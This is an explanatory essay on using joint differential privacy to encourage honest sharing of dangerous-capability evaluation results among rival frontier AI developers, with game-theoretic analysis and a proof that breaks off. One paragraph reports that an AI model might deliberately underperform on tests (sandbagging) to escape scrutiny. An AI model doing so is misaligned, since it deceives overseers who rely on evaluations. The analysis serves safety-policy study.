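# Joint differential privacy and honest sharing of dangerous-capability results among rival AI developers

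## What would AI developers share about dangerous capabilities, and why might they not tell the truth?

Joint differential privacy is a mathematical guarantee for when a central party collects confidential information from many participants and gives each of them private advice. It limits how much any one participant's information can change the advice the others receive. In games with very many players, this guarantee makes honest reporting nearly the best choice for everyone.

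Companies that build frontier AI models, the most capable general-purpose systems of their day, test them for dangerous abilities, such as carrying out cyberattacks or helping someone make a biological weapon. Each company could better judge when to release a model if it knew what its rivals had found. But the results are sensitive, and a company that shares them may have reasons to distort them. Whether a privacy guarantee could help depends on what companies have to share and what they would gain by misreporting it.

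### What an evaluation produces

A dangerous-capability evaluation is a test of whether an AI model could help cause large-scale harm. Before releasing a model, a developer usually runs many of these tests on it, compares the results with thresholds in its own safety policy, and publishes part of the outcome in a document called a system card.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), released with the model on 3 September, contains a long chapter of these results. One of the cybersecurity tests, ExploitBench, gives the model 41 known flaws in V8, the JavaScript engine of the Chrome browser, and asks it to turn each into a working attack. The model gets the source code, a short description of the bug and the patch that fixed it, but no example attack. Each flaw has 16 milestones, from reaching the faulty code to running any code the attacker chooses. If any of five attempts reaches the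 last milestone, the model earns full marks for that flaw. Otherwise it earns the share of the 16 milestones it reached across the attempts. The final score is the average over the 41 flaws. Astra scored 100%, even on the lowest reasoning setting OpenAI tried.

OpenAI thinks this figure may be too high, because Astra's training data may have included some of these old flaws. In one task, the model failed to exploit the intended 2023 flaw, then recalled a different one from 2024 and used that to break in. Memorization is less of a concern with Sandbox Bench, an internal test of 22 targets in which all but one of the vulnerabilities were previously unknown. Astra succeeded against 10 of the 22, up from one for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol.

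OpenAI compares evidence like this with the levels in its Preparedness Framework, its policy on severe risks. A model reaches the Critical level in cybersecurity if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended real systems with no human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets given only a high-level goal. No single score is enough to establish either ability, so OpenAI weighed the benchmarks together with trials run by experts. It concluded that Astra meets the threshold, the first of its models to do so.

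Results also depend on how hard testers work to bring out what a model can do, using prompts, tools, computing time and extra training. Evaluators call this elicitation. OpenAI describes its results as a lower bound because more elicitation might have revealed more capability. In its own expert-led trial, the company gave Astra web access and up to 64 subagents (helper agents that share the work). Astra broke into a browser after 29 hours. The experts then found that this build lacked some of the normal defences, and Astra took another 12 hours to adapt its attack to the official stable release. Irregular, an outside security firm, tested the model without public internet access. It saw Astra solve 86 of 226 challenges on real software and hardware, but saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. Two competent teams reached rather different findings about the same model, though effort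 may not explain the whole gap, because their targets differed as well as their conditions.

Developers can also choose how to score a test. On a 60-question test of hands-on biological know-how, Astra answered 63.33% correctly, below the 80% threshold that OpenAI had derived from expert answers. But Astra had refused to answer many of the questions, and its score rose to 90% when OpenAI counted every refusal as a success. OpenAI published both numbers and, as a precaution, treated the model as above the threshold. A company that wanted to stay below it could have truthfully reported only the lower number.

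### What becomes public and what stays inside

Much of this is already public, so a confidential exchange between rivals would have to add something. Two days before the Astra release, Anthropic published a system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 that covers ExploitBench and ExploitGym, two tests OpenAI also used. Outsiders can therefore compare the two companies, but only within limits, because companies may run or score the same test differently. OpenAI's changes to its ExploitBench scoring and test infrastructure since its previous card pushed scores up slightly.

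*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scores twelve companies' written commitments to disclose evaluation results, with scores ranging from 0% to 77%. Anthropic scores highest, while OpenAI and Microsoft each score 64%. Google DeepMind, at 43%, aims to inform governments if a model reaches a critical level and poses a material risk to public safety, but does not commit to publishing its results. These scores measure only what companies promise, and a company may well publish more than that.

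The largest gap concerns unreleased models. On 7 August 2026, four weeks before releasing Astra, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could no longer rule out the Critical level for the model, a conclusion it had reached the night before. The announcement gave no scores or release date. Rivals could learn from it that the model was near or over OpenAI's Critical threshold, but not by how much or on which tests.

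The public learned even less in December, when Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) disclosed that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies had told the US government. They restricted access to the findings and withheld their methods and the exact timelines of discovery. Security is an obvious reason for this, since an attacker could use the methods. A competitor could also use the timelines to estimate roughly how far along each company's unreleased models were.

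Test methods are awkward to share for a related reason. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) treats some work on assessing dangerous capabilities as an area of mutual interest, where competitors can gain from cooperating. But it also warns that techniques for drawing out more dangerous abilities, as opposed to merely testing for them, could be sensitive. Developers have shared little such detail. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compares three developers' reports from spring 2025 with a reporting standard for chemical and biological tests, and finds example questions and elicitation conditions among the weakest areas. The standard itself, *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), draws on a literature in which reports often fail to convey how limited and uncertain the tests are. Any scheme for pooling results is affected by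 missing detail about elicitation, because a score of 0.6 after a light effort means something different from the same score after a month of hard work.

Developers keep the details of working attacks private until the flaw is fixed. For Astra, OpenAI withheld the names and configurations of the compromised products and how the attacks worked. It also keeps a fuller internal report on its safeguards and publishes a summary. Release plans are also sensitive, because a competitor that knows a launch is three weeks away can time its own in response, and companies that exchange such plans may face antitrust problems.

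### Reasons to understate, overstate or withhold

A high score on a dangerous-capability test can lead to extra work and restrictions for the developer. When OpenAI could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level, it tightened the isolation of its test environments, strengthened the encryption of the model's weights, monitored every agentic use of Astra and paused internal work that did not meet the new requirements. At launch it extended monitoring to all outside use in which the model operates tools, which OpenAI says takes a significant amount of computing. OpenAI took these measures and announced the rating itself, so the episode isn't evidence of dishonesty, but it gives an idea of what a company could avoid by scoring just below the threshold.

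Governments also attach consequences to such thresholds. *Emergent Strategic Reasoning Risks in AI* (2026) describes how an AI model might deliberately underperform on a test, a behaviour called sandbagging, to escape the extra scrutiny, reporting duties or deployment limits that a high result would trigger. A company faces the same thresholds and has an easier way to stay below them. It can test with less effort and truthfully report what it finds. Nobody could tell from the score alone whether the model lacked the capability or the company had tested it weakly.

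The motive to overstate is more speculative, because the case for it rests on incentives alone. Suppose that developers pool their results and become more cautious when many of them are over a danger line. A developer could then falsely claim a dangerous result, so that its rivals delay while it releases its own model with less competition. It might also want to look further ahead than it is, to impress investors or customers who buy AI for cyberdefence. Exaggerating is much less risky in a confidential claim about an unreleased model than in a public claim about a released one, which customers can test. A figure can also be too high without any intent to mislead, as when OpenAI counts refusals as successes to get a cautious upper estimate.

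Withholding is the best documented of these problems, partly because developers describe it themselves. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include the largest American developers, published the issue brief *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* in May 2026. The brief says that sharing quickly loses its value if participants fear regulatory penalties, competitive disadvantage or legal liability, and that organisations "will rationally limit what they share" if taking part in an exchange could trigger a duty to report to a regulator. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026), which concerns outside assessors working with developers, notes that detailed reports risk exposing vulnerabilities and proprietary information, and that this may make companies less willing to take part.

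A developer may also be selectively silent, running an evaluation on several versions of a model, or running several evaluations, and reporting only some of the results. *Evaluation Cards* (2026), a proposed format for reporting tests, calls this the file-drawer risk and would have evaluators explain how they deal with unreported results. If a developer ran five cyberattack tests and submitted only the mildest result, the score would be genuine, but it would mislead a recipient who didn't know about the other four tests.

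Some withholding is plainly responsible. Few people would want the mathematics behind the December findings circulated widely before banks and governments had moved to safer cryptography. But a company may say that information is too sensitive to share whether it is protecting the public or its own lead, and a rival will have trouble telling which.

### The Frontier Model Forum agreement

AI developers already have a channel for exchanging this kind of information, the Frontier Model Forum, a non-profit that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI set up in 2023. Its members fund it through fees, and their representatives make up its operating board, according to the Forum's *Our mission*. Amazon and Meta joined in May 2024, and the May 2026 brief still listed the same six members. To join, a company must, among other criteria, show that it has the expertise and resources to develop frontier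 models or deploy them at scale, according to the Forum's *Membership*.

On 28 March 2025 the organisation announced that every member had signed an agreement to share information about risks peculiar to frontier AI. The agreement is voluntary and, as the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* sets out, it covers three categories:

- Vulnerabilities, weaknesses and exploitable flaws, such as jailbreaks (prompts that get round a model's safeguards) and attempts to corrupt training data.
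- Threats, meaning attempts to gain unauthorised access to models or to manipulate them, with information about who is behind the attempts and how they work.
- Capabilities of concern, meaning abilities that could cause large-scale harm to society, such as help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, offensive cyberattacks, and the ability of a model to act autonomously.

Evaluation results fall under "capabilities of concern." The agreement also restricts how recipients may use what they learn. The Frontier Model Forum's May 2026 brief lists nine permitted uses, including threat detection, model evaluations, safety research and incident planning, all tied to making AI safer and more secure.

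The Frontier Model Forum reported on its first year in *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities*, published in February 2026. It said members had shared information covered by the agreement, such as security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and improved safety protocols. The Forum had also used the agreement to develop resources on prompts with both legitimate and harmful uses in cybersecurity and biology. It planned to try sharing with companies outside its membership, starting with other frontier developers.

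None of the examples is a capability score. The summary may simply have left such scores out, but their absence fits the incentives. A jailbreak that works on one company's model may well work on another's, so members gain by warning each other, and the warning reveals little about whose model is stronger. The same incentives apply to model copying, where the adversary is outside the group. Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026) reports, citing people familiar with the matter, that the three companies have been exchanging information through the Forum to detect Chinese competitors that extract their models' outputs. Capability results, however, rank the members against one another, so their success in sharing jailbreaks is weak evidence that they would be equally candid about capabilities.

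The Frontier Model Forum has not disclosed how many items its members have shared or which company shared what. It also has not disclosed whether members exchange results for unreleased models, how soon after a test they share results, whether anyone checks submissions, or what happens to a member that submits a false one. In May the Forum credited the exchange with concrete safety and security improvements at member firms, but gave no example that an outsider could examine. Its *Publications* list contained no further progress report as of September 2026.

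Three of the members, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, hope to launch another institution, a standards body without government oversight, by the end of 2026 or early in 2027, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*. Stan (2026) reports in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* that the proposed name is the Standards Authority for Frontier AI and that the model is FINRA, the self-regulatory organisation of American brokerage firms.

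### The problem as a game

Game theory, the mathematical study of decisions whose outcomes depend on what others decide, has standard terms for this situation. Each developer is a player, and its type is the private information it holds, here its true evaluation results. Its report is what it tells others about its type, which may be false. A mediator collects the reports and suggests an action to each player, but cannot force anyone to follow it. Each player then acts, and its payoff, the value of the outcome to that player, depends on its own action and everyone else's.

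In an equilibrium, no player can gain by changing its behaviour if the others don't change theirs. If honest reporting is an equilibrium, a developer that expects its rivals to be honest gains nothing by lying. In an approximate equilibrium, it might gain by lying, but at most a small, stated amount.

The Forum is only partly a mediator in this sense. It gives members a channel for information, but its public documents mention no private advice to individual members about what to do with a model. The nine permitted uses also don't include timing a release, although one of them, informing internal safety policies, is close to this.

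In a fictional example, six developers have each run the same cyberattack test on a new model. Scores range from 0 to 1, and the danger threshold is 0.7.

| Developer | True score | Over the line? |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.82 | Yes |
| B | 0.74 | Yes |
| C | 0.71 | Yes |
| D | 0.55 | No |
| E | 0.40 | No |
| F | 0.30 | No |

Each developer knows only its own score. Each must choose between releasing its model now and waiting until it has built stronger safeguards. The difference between a developer's best and worst outcomes is $1 billion, and the developer could gain $200 million from a false report. On a scale where the worst outcome is 0 and the best is 1, the lie is worth 0.2.

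The example is simpler than reality. Real developers use different thresholds, run some tests that nobody else runs, and put different amounts of effort into the tests they have in common. A single score on a common scale removes these differences and leaves only the question of whether developers report honestly.

Suppose the mediator counts how many reports are over the line and recommends waiting to more developers as the count rises. Developer D has a true score of 0.55 but reports 0.75. The mediator now counts four dangerous models when there are only three, and advises one or two more of D's rivals to wait. D ignores its own advice, releases at once and wins customers its rivals would have won. Developer C might prefer to lie in the other direction. If it reports 0.69 instead of 0.71, the count drops from three to two, which would suit C if a count of three would put pressure on everyone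 over the line to delay. A change in how refusals were counted moved one of Astra's scores by more than 26 percentage points, so C would hardly need to falsify anything to lower its score by 0.02.

In both cases the profit comes from what the other developers do. The mediator's advice is not binding, so D can release its model without lying, whatever the mediator recommends. But it needs the mediator's advice to make its rivals wait. If D's report hardly affected the advice to the other five, most of the $200 million would disappear, along with most of D's reason to lie. However, D's model might one day really score 0.75, and the other five would then have good reason to want advice that took D's report into account.

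## What does joint differential privacy guarantee?

Joint differential privacy sets a numerical limit on how much one developer's report, such as D's, can change the advice its rivals receive. It adapts differential privacy, a definition from 2006. Large technology companies and the US Census Bureau have used differential privacy to protect confidential data, according to NIST, the American standards institute.

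### Differential privacy

A mediator holds one report from each of n players and publishes a result. The procedure involves some randomness, so the same reports can lead to different results. Let M stand for the procedure, t for one player's report and r for the reports of everybody else. M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if the following holds for every player, every two reports t and t′ that the player might send, every r, and every set B of possible results:

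Pr[M(t, r) ∈ B] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(t′, r) ∈ B] + δ

The probability of a result in B when the player reports t is at most e^ε times the probability when the player reports t′, plus δ. B can be any set of results, such as all those in which the published average is above 0.6. The bound also holds with t and t′ swapped, so it limits how far a probability can fall as well as rise.

The number δ allows for rare failures. Steinke (2022), in *Composition of Differential Privacy & Privacy Amplification by Subsampling*, recommends keeping δ tiny, for example below one in a million, while ε can be around 1. If δ is zero, ε alone describes the guarantee.

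Suppose an observer already knows every report except D's, and thinks it equally likely that D reported 0.55 or 0.75. The published result can make the observer more confident of one or the other, but only up to a limit that depends on ε (with δ at zero):

| ε | Largest change in any probability (factor e^ε) | Highest confidence the observer can reach, starting from 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.11 | 52% |
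| 0.5 | 1.65 | 62% |
| 1 | 2.72 | 73% |
| 4 | 54.6 | 98% |

Players may also refuse to take part. *Robust Mediators in Large Games* (Kearns, Pai and colleagues, 2015) treats a refusal as another possible report, so the inequality covers it too. The result then reveals little about whether a given player took part.

### Adding noise to an average

The usual way to meet the definition is to add random noise to the true answer. The amount of noise depends on the answer's sensitivity, which is the most that one player can change it. For an average of n scores between 0 and 1, the sensitivity is 1/n, because a player that changes its score from 0 to 1 raises the average by 1/n.

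The Laplace mechanism draws the noise from the Laplace distribution, which has a sharp peak at zero and falls away equally on both sides. Its density at x is (1/(2b)) × e^(−|x|/b), where b is the scale of the noise. Kamath, Kumar and Manurangsi (2026), in *Differential Privacy Meets Fixed Parameter Tractability*, give the general rule that b should equal the sensitivity divided by ε. For the average, b is therefore 1/(nε).

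This works because the density falls by a factor of e each time the distance from the peak grows by b. If one player changes its report, the peak moves by at most 1/n. The density at any published value then changes by a factor of at most e^((1/n)/b), which is e^ε.

With 1,000 players and ε = 0.5, the scale is 1/(1,000 × 0.5) = 0.002, which is also the average size of the error. If the true average is 0.587, the mediator might publish 0.589. The error exceeds 0.01 less than 1% of the time. A player that raises its report from 0.55 to 0.75 moves the true average by 0.0002, a tenth of the typical error, so an observer would find the change very hard to detect.

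Here privacy reduces accuracy by almost nothing, but only because there are so many players. NIST warns that small groups stand out and may need more noise, and six developers are a very small group.

### Why the definition rules out personal advice

Every developer receives the same average, but the mediator also advises each one individually. Under ordinary differential privacy, the advice to D is part of the output, so even that advice can depend only slightly on D's own report.

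Suppose the mediator should tell a developer to wait if its score is above 0.7 and to release otherwise, and must give the correct advice with probability at least a in both cases. The mediator must then say "wait" with probability at least a after a report of 0.82, and at most 1 − a after a report of 0.30. With δ at zero, differential privacy requires a ≤ e^ε × (1 − a). At ε = 0.5, a cannot exceed 62%, compared with 50% for a coin toss. A smaller ε lowers this limit further.

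The same obstacle appears wherever a mechanism has to treat people according to their own data. Jacobsen and Kohli (2026), in *Privacy, Prediction, and Allocation*, study aid programmes, where ordinary differential privacy would stop the aid a person receives from depending much on how poor that person is. Kearns and colleagues point out that the difficulty is general in games, because a player's action in any reasonable equilibrium has to depend on its own type. Players also have no incentive to report truthfully if their reports barely affect anyone's advice, including their own, as Chen, Egerstedt and Wang (2025) observe in *Ensuring Truthfulness in Distributed Aggregative Optimization*.

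### The joint definition

Kearns, Pai and colleagues (2013), in *Mechanism Design in Large Games*, introduced joint differential privacy to get round this. The mediator now sends each player a separate private message. Call the player who changes its report player i, and write M(t, r)₋ᵢ for the list of messages to everyone except i. M is (ε, δ)-jointly differentially private if, for every player i, every t, t′ and r, and every set B of possible message lists for the other n − 1 players,

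Pr[M(t, r)₋ᵢ ∈ B] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(t′, r)₋ᵢ ∈ B] + δ

The only relaxation is that the inequality leaves out player i's own message. The bound still applies to every player and every combination of reports. When D's report crosses 0.7, D's advice can switch from "release" to "wait" with certainty, but the advice to the other five can change only slightly.

The guarantee is called "joint" because its bound covers the other players' messages taken together. A weaker definition that bounded each message separately would not be enough. Suppose the mediator tosses a fair coin and tells A the outcome. It tells B the same outcome if D is over the danger line, and the opposite outcome if D is not. A and B each see a fair coin toss, which on its own carries no information about D. But if they compare messages, they learn which side of the line D is on. Joint differential privacy forbids this scheme because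 the pair of messages depends heavily on D's report.

Other relaxations give up a different part of the protection. *Indifferential Privacy* (2025) deals with dark pools, private trading venues where buyers and sellers hide the size of their orders. Its definition stops protecting an order's size once the venue has fully executed the order, which lets the venue always match the largest possible number of units. This suits traders who mind exposure less once their orders are filled, but it suits developers less well because a capability score can stay sensitive after the mediator has given its advice.

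### The billboard lemma

Hsu, Huang and colleagues (2013) prove the billboard lemma in *Private Matchings and Allocations*. It lets the mediator design one public signal instead of thousands of private messages that jointly satisfy the inequality. The mediator computes a signal that satisfies ordinary differential privacy and posts it where everyone can see it. If each player's advice depends only on this signal and that player's own data, the whole scheme is jointly differentially private with the same ε and δ.

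To prove this, suppose player i changes its report. The other players' data stay the same, so their advice can change only if the signal changes. Any event concerning their advice is therefore an event concerning the signal, which already satisfies the inequality.

With 1,000 developers instead of six, the mediator could count how many report a score above 0.7, add Laplace noise with scale 0.002 to their share of the total, and publish the result. Every developer knows to wait if its own score is above 0.7 and the published share is above 40%, and to release otherwise. If 450 developers report scores above 0.7, the mediator might publish 45.2%. A developer with a score of 0.82 then waits, and one with 0.55 releases. If the second developer had reported 0.75, the share before noise would have been 45.1% instead of 45.0%, and its rivals would almost certainly have received the same advice.

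A false report has more effect when the count is close to the cut-off. If exactly 400 developers are over the line, the published share exceeds 40% half the time. One false report raises the share before noise is added to 40.1%, and the probability to about 70%. A single developer can therefore raise the chance that 400 rivals will wait by about 20 percentage points, even though the scheme satisfies the definition with ε = 0.5. With ε = 0.1, the probability would rise only to about 55%. Joint differential privacy limits how much a report can change probabilities, but not how many developers are affected when the advice changes.

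Hsu and colleagues apply the lemma to a harder problem, in which a mediator must assign goods to buyers who keep their preferences secret. There are several types of goods, with s identical copies of each. The mediator simulates an auction:

1. Each buyer without a good bids for the type whose value to that buyer most exceeds its current price.
2. The latest bidders for a type hold its copies, and earlier bidders lose theirs and bid again.
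3. Each time a type attracts roughly s more bids, its price rises by a small step.

The mediator publishes only noisy running counts of the bids, from which anyone can work out the prices. A buyer that knows its own preferences can replay its own bids against this history to find out which good it gets. Nobody pays the prices, which only coordinate the assignment. Noise in the counts could result in too many buyers getting the same good, so the mediator holds some copies in reserve.

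The method comes close to the best possible assignment when there are enough copies of each type. Hsu and colleagues also prove that no jointly differentially private method can get close to the best assignment if the number of copies stays fixed while the market grows.

Jacobsen and Kohli use a simpler billboard to allocate aid. It shows a noisy welfare cut-off, and people below it qualify. In *Truthful Linear Regression* (2015), each person's output is a payment computed from a public estimate and that person's own data. Kamath and colleagues place joint differential privacy in a wider family of methods. In these, a private "encoder" publishes a hint, and a "decoder" combines it with the original data to recover a full solution. The decoder in their general model sees all the data, whereas a player using a billboard needs only its own data.

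### Coalitions and visible actions

The inequality covers all the other messages together, so it still holds when rivals pool them. In the six-developer case, A, B, C, E and F could combine their advice and still learn little from it about D's report. They might learn more from their own test results if developers' results tend to be correlated, but that knowledge wouldn't come from the mediator's use of D's report.

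A coalition can also send false reports together. When δ is zero, each member that changes its report multiplies the bound on everyone else's messages by e^ε, so k members can change the probability of those messages by a factor of up to e^(kε). At ε = 0.5, that limit is 4.5 for three members and 1.65 for one.

Hsu and colleagues note that a buyer's preferences stay private only as long as the buyer doesn't reveal the good it received. This condition matters a great deal for AI developers because the advice they receive is about whether to release a model, and everybody can see a release. Suppose the mediator has published a share of 45% and D then delays its launch. If rivals know the rule and believe D follows its advice, they can conclude that D's score is above 0.7. Joint differential privacy restricts only what the mediator's messages to others reveal about D, so it doesn't prevent rivals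 from inferring this from D's behaviour.

### Repeated rounds

Developers release new models several times a year, so they would want advice more than once, and each round reveals a little more. Steinke gives the example of an employer that sees a regularly updated count of employees receiving prenatal care. If the count rises on the day a new employee starts, the employer can guess that the new employee is pregnant, even though each count looks harmless by itself.

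Noise prevents such an exact comparison, but the protection still weakens with every release. If the mediator draws fresh noise each time, the probability of a whole series of results is the product of the probabilities in each round. The factors of e^ε also multiply, so k rounds at ε each give a total of kε. The same total applies to joint differential privacy if "result" means everything the other players see.

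Eight quarterly rounds at ε = 0.5 add up to ε = 4. An observer that initially considered two possible histories of D's reports equally likely could then become 98% confident in one of them. To keep the total at 0.5 over two years, the mediator would have to run each round at ε = 0.0625, which with 1,000 players would raise the scale of the noise from 0.002 to 0.016. Designers call the total a privacy budget because more accuracy in one round leaves less of it for the others.

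Steinke shows that simple addition gives the best possible bound when δ is zero. But his worst case requires the noise to be positive in every round, which has a probability of 1 in 256 over eight rounds. A small δ lets the analysis ignore such rare events, and the total then grows roughly with the square root of the number of rounds. *Inducing Approximately Optimal Flow Using Truthful Mediators* (2015) uses this result for a mediator in a traffic game. The square-root bound is smaller than simple addition only over many rounds. For eight rounds at ε = 0.5 and δ of one in a million, the standard square-root formula gives a total above 7, while simple addition gives 4.

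Jacobsen and Kohli restate joint differential privacy using zero-concentrated differential privacy, which is better suited to repeated rounds. It replaces ε and δ with one number, ψ, which bounds the Rényi divergences, a family of distances between the two probability distributions, instead of the single worst ratio. The values of ψ add up over rounds, and the equivalent ε grows roughly with the square root of their sum when that sum is small. Like the original, their version leaves out the player's own message, and the billboard lemma still holds.

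Some work on sequential decisions uses "joint differential privacy" to mean a guarantee about a single round. *Differential Privacy in Kernelized Contextual Bandits via Random Projections* (2025) defines two histories as neighbours if they differ in one round's data. This makes sense when each round concerns a different person, such as a new patient or website visitor. But a developer that reports every quarter would need protection for its whole series of reports, so it would have to add up the privacy loss from every round in which it appears.

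### The mediator sees everything

Joint differential privacy covers only what the mediator sends out. The mediator collects every report in full, and each player needs a secure channel to send theirs. An employee could leak the scores or an intruder could steal them without violating the definition, because neither event is part of the mechanism M.

Players that don't trust the mediator could add noise to their scores before sending them, which is called local differential privacy. This makes the results much less accurate. A single score between 0 and 1 has a sensitivity of 1, so each player needs noise with a scale of 1/ε, or 2 when ε is 0.5. Much of this noise cancels out in an average over 1,000 players, but the standard deviation of the error is still about 0.09, compared with 0.003 when a trusted mediator adds the noise once.

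Players could also exchange noisy messages directly, without a mediator. In *Differentially Private Equilibrium Finding in Polymatrix Games*, Liu, Farina and Ozdaglar (2025) study games made up of many two-player interactions. They prove that if an eavesdropper can read every communication channel, no method can make both the privacy loss and the distance from equilibrium approach zero as the number of players grows. If the eavesdropper can read only a limited number of channels, their algorithm achieves both, provided that distance from equilibrium is measured by how much a player could gain by deviating.

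Chen and colleagues achieve joint differential privacy without a central party. Their participants repeatedly exchange noisy estimates with their neighbours, as electric car owners might to coordinate charging times. Ordinarily, the privacy loss would keep growing with the number of exchanges. Chen and colleagues choose the step sizes and the noise together so that the most a participant can gain by lying stays finite however long the process runs. In the earlier methods they cite, this guarantee is gradually lost. Participants must still carry out the algorithm as designed. The method assumes that they may lie for their own benefit but won't try to sabotage the computation.

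## Why does hiding each report make honesty nearly the best choice?

McSherry and Talwar's *Mechanism Design via Differential Privacy* (2007) uses ordinary differential privacy to design auctions in which bidders have little reason to lie about what they would pay, because each bid has only a limited effect on the outcome. Extending this argument to joint differential privacy also requires the mediator's advice to form an equilibrium.

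### A small effect means a small reward

Suppose every outcome is worth between 0 and 1 to a player, and δ is zero. The player's expected payoff is the sum of each outcome's value times its probability. Changing the player's report can multiply each probability by at most e^ε, so it can multiply the expected payoff by at most e^ε too.

Roth (2014), in *Intro to Differential Privacy for Game Theorists, and Digital Goods Auctions*, shows how privacy limits the gain from lying. Suppose payoffs run from 0 for a developer's worst outcome to 1 for its best, and the expected payoff is H from honesty and L from a lie. Privacy guarantees that H is at least e^(−ε) × L. Since e^(−ε) is at least 1 − ε and L is at most 1, H is at least L − ε, so the lie gains at most ε in expectation. If the best and worst outcomes are $1 billion apart, ε = 0.1 limits the expected gain to $100 million.

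Roth adds that the argument fails if payoffs can be negative. An honest player could then have an expected payoff of exactly 0, and a limit on the factor by which a payoff can grow is meaningless when that payoff is 0. Counting the worst outcome as 0 solves this.

This guarantee holds whatever the other players report, even if they all lie. But the same calculation works for any two reports, true or false. Nissim, Smorodinsky and Tennenholtz (2010), in *Approximately Optimal Mechanism Design via Differential Privacy*, object that every report is therefore nearly as good as every other, so the truth has no particular advantage. They add that a lie can even be the better choice in all circumstances. For example, a software company might ask buyers what its program is worth to them, then pick a whole-dollar price at random, favouring prices that would bring in more revenue. A buyer who values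 the program at $50 gains nothing from a price of $50. Reporting $49 makes that price slightly less likely and every other price, including the cheaper ones, slightly more likely, so the lie helps the buyer a little and never hurts.

*Privacy and Mechanism Design* (Pai and Roth, 2013) describes a partial remedy in which reports are binding, so anyone who reports a value at or above the price must buy. A buyer who exaggerates may then have to pay more than the program is worth to them, and one who reports far too little may miss a bargain. Understating by a dollar is still slightly profitable, but large lies become risky because each buyer's result now depends directly on their report.

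### Why joint privacy is not enough by itself

Joint differential privacy puts no limit on this kind of dependence, so it leaves a new way to profit from lying. Suppose a badly designed mediator looks at each report separately and wrongly advises developers above the danger line to release and those below it to wait. No report affects anyone else's message, so the scheme satisfies joint differential privacy with ε = 0. Yet a developer that intends to follow the advice will get better advice by lying about which side of the line it is on.

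Kearns and colleagues rule this out by requiring the advice to be an approximate equilibrium of the game that the reports describe. Pai and Roth explain the idea with a navigation service that most of a city uses. A driver might try to get a faster route by entering a false destination, or by entering the true one and then ignoring the directions. If her entry barely affects the routes other drivers get, she can't reduce the traffic on her own route by lying. And if the service already assigns her the fastest route given everyone else's, she can't find a better one by lying or by ignoring the directions.

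### Beach or mountains?

Without privacy, a mediator can't compute just any equilibrium, advise players to follow it, and expect honest reports, even when there are thousands of players and each has little effect on the others' payoffs. Game theorists call such a game λ-large, meaning that a player that changes its action changes any other player's payoff by at most λ. The player's own payoff may change by any amount.

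Kearns and colleagues give a counterexample in their 2013 paper. Each person in a large group must go either to the beach or to the mountains. People prefer one or the other, but they also like company. If p is the share of the other people who choose the beach, the payoffs are:

| | Goes to the beach | Goes to the mountains |
|---|---|---|
| Prefers the beach | 10p | 5(1 − p) |
| Prefers the mountains | 5p | 10(1 − p) |

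If everyone else is at the beach, even someone who prefers the mountains gets 5 at the beach and 0 alone in the mountains. So everyone going to the beach is an equilibrium whatever people prefer, and everyone going to the mountains is too.

Now suppose a mediator sends everyone to the beach if fewer than half of those who report prefer it, and to the mountains otherwise. Of 1,001 people, 500 prefer the beach and 501 prefer the mountains. If all are honest, everyone goes to the beach, and those who prefer the mountains get 5 each. If one of those 501 people claims to prefer the beach, the count becomes 501 to 500, everyone goes to the mountains, and the liar gets 10. Refusing to report works just as well, because 500 out of 1,000 is no longer fewer than half.

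This game is λ-large with λ = 0.01, because one person who moves changes p by a thousandth. Yet a single report changes every payoff by 5. As Cummings, Kearns and colleagues (2014) point out in *Privacy and Truthful Equilibrium Selection for Aggregative Games*, a large game limits how much a player's action affects other players' payoffs, whereas a mediator needs a limit on how much a player's report affects the computation of the advice.

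The rule in the example is perverse because it favours the minority. A simple majority vote would give nobody a reason to lie. But Kearns and colleagues argue that the instability is general. A small change in the inputs can completely change which exact equilibrium best meets a given goal.

Adding noise removes most of the incentive to lie, even with the perverse rule. Suppose the mediator adds Laplace noise of scale 10 (ε = 0.1) to the number of people who say they prefer the beach, then compares the result with 500.5. If everyone is honest, the chance of choosing the beach is 52.4%. If one person who prefers the mountains lies, it falls to 47.6%. The lie raises that person's expected payoff by 0.24, compared with 5 without noise.

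### The theorem and its proof

Theorem 1 of *Robust Mediators in Large Games* (Kearns et al., 2015) combines the two conditions. Its mediator is weak, meaning that it cannot verify reports. Players may lie to it, refuse to report or ignore its advice. Under the theorem's private-values assumption, each player's payoff depends on that player's own type and everyone's actions, but not on the other players' types.

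Suppose that the mediator satisfies (ε, δ)-joint differential privacy and that, with probability at least 1 − β, its advice is an η-approximate Nash equilibrium of the game described by the reports. In a Nash equilibrium of the kind used here, each player has one definite action. "η-approximate" means that a player could gain at most η by switching to another while the others keep to theirs. The theorem then states that if everyone else reports honestly and follows the advice, a player can gain at most

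η′ = η + U(ε + β + δ)

by doing anything else. This η′ is the slack. The symbols have the following meanings, with illustrative values for the case in which a developer's best and worst outcomes are $1 billion apart:

| Symbol | Meaning | Illustrative value |
|---|---|---|
| U | The most that any outcome can be worth, with the worst outcome counted as 0 | 1 |
| η | The most a player could gain by switching actions when the mediator has found an approximate equilibrium | 0.03 |
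| β | The probability that the mediator fails to find one | 0.01 |
| ε | The main privacy parameter | 0.1 |
| δ | The allowance for rare privacy failures | 0.000001 |

With these values, the slack is just over 0.14, or about $140 million. A mediator that achieved them would rule out the $200 million gain from lying in the six-developer example, but it might still allow a gain of $100 million.

For the proof, let t be the player's true type and t′ a false one. Let a be the action the mediator advises for the player, and b the list of actions it advises for everyone else. The player's payoff is u(a, b), and best(b) is the action that gives the player the highest payoff against b. E_honest is the average over the mediator's random choices when the player reports t, and E_lie is the same average when it reports t′. We assume for now that the mediator finds an approximate equilibrium.

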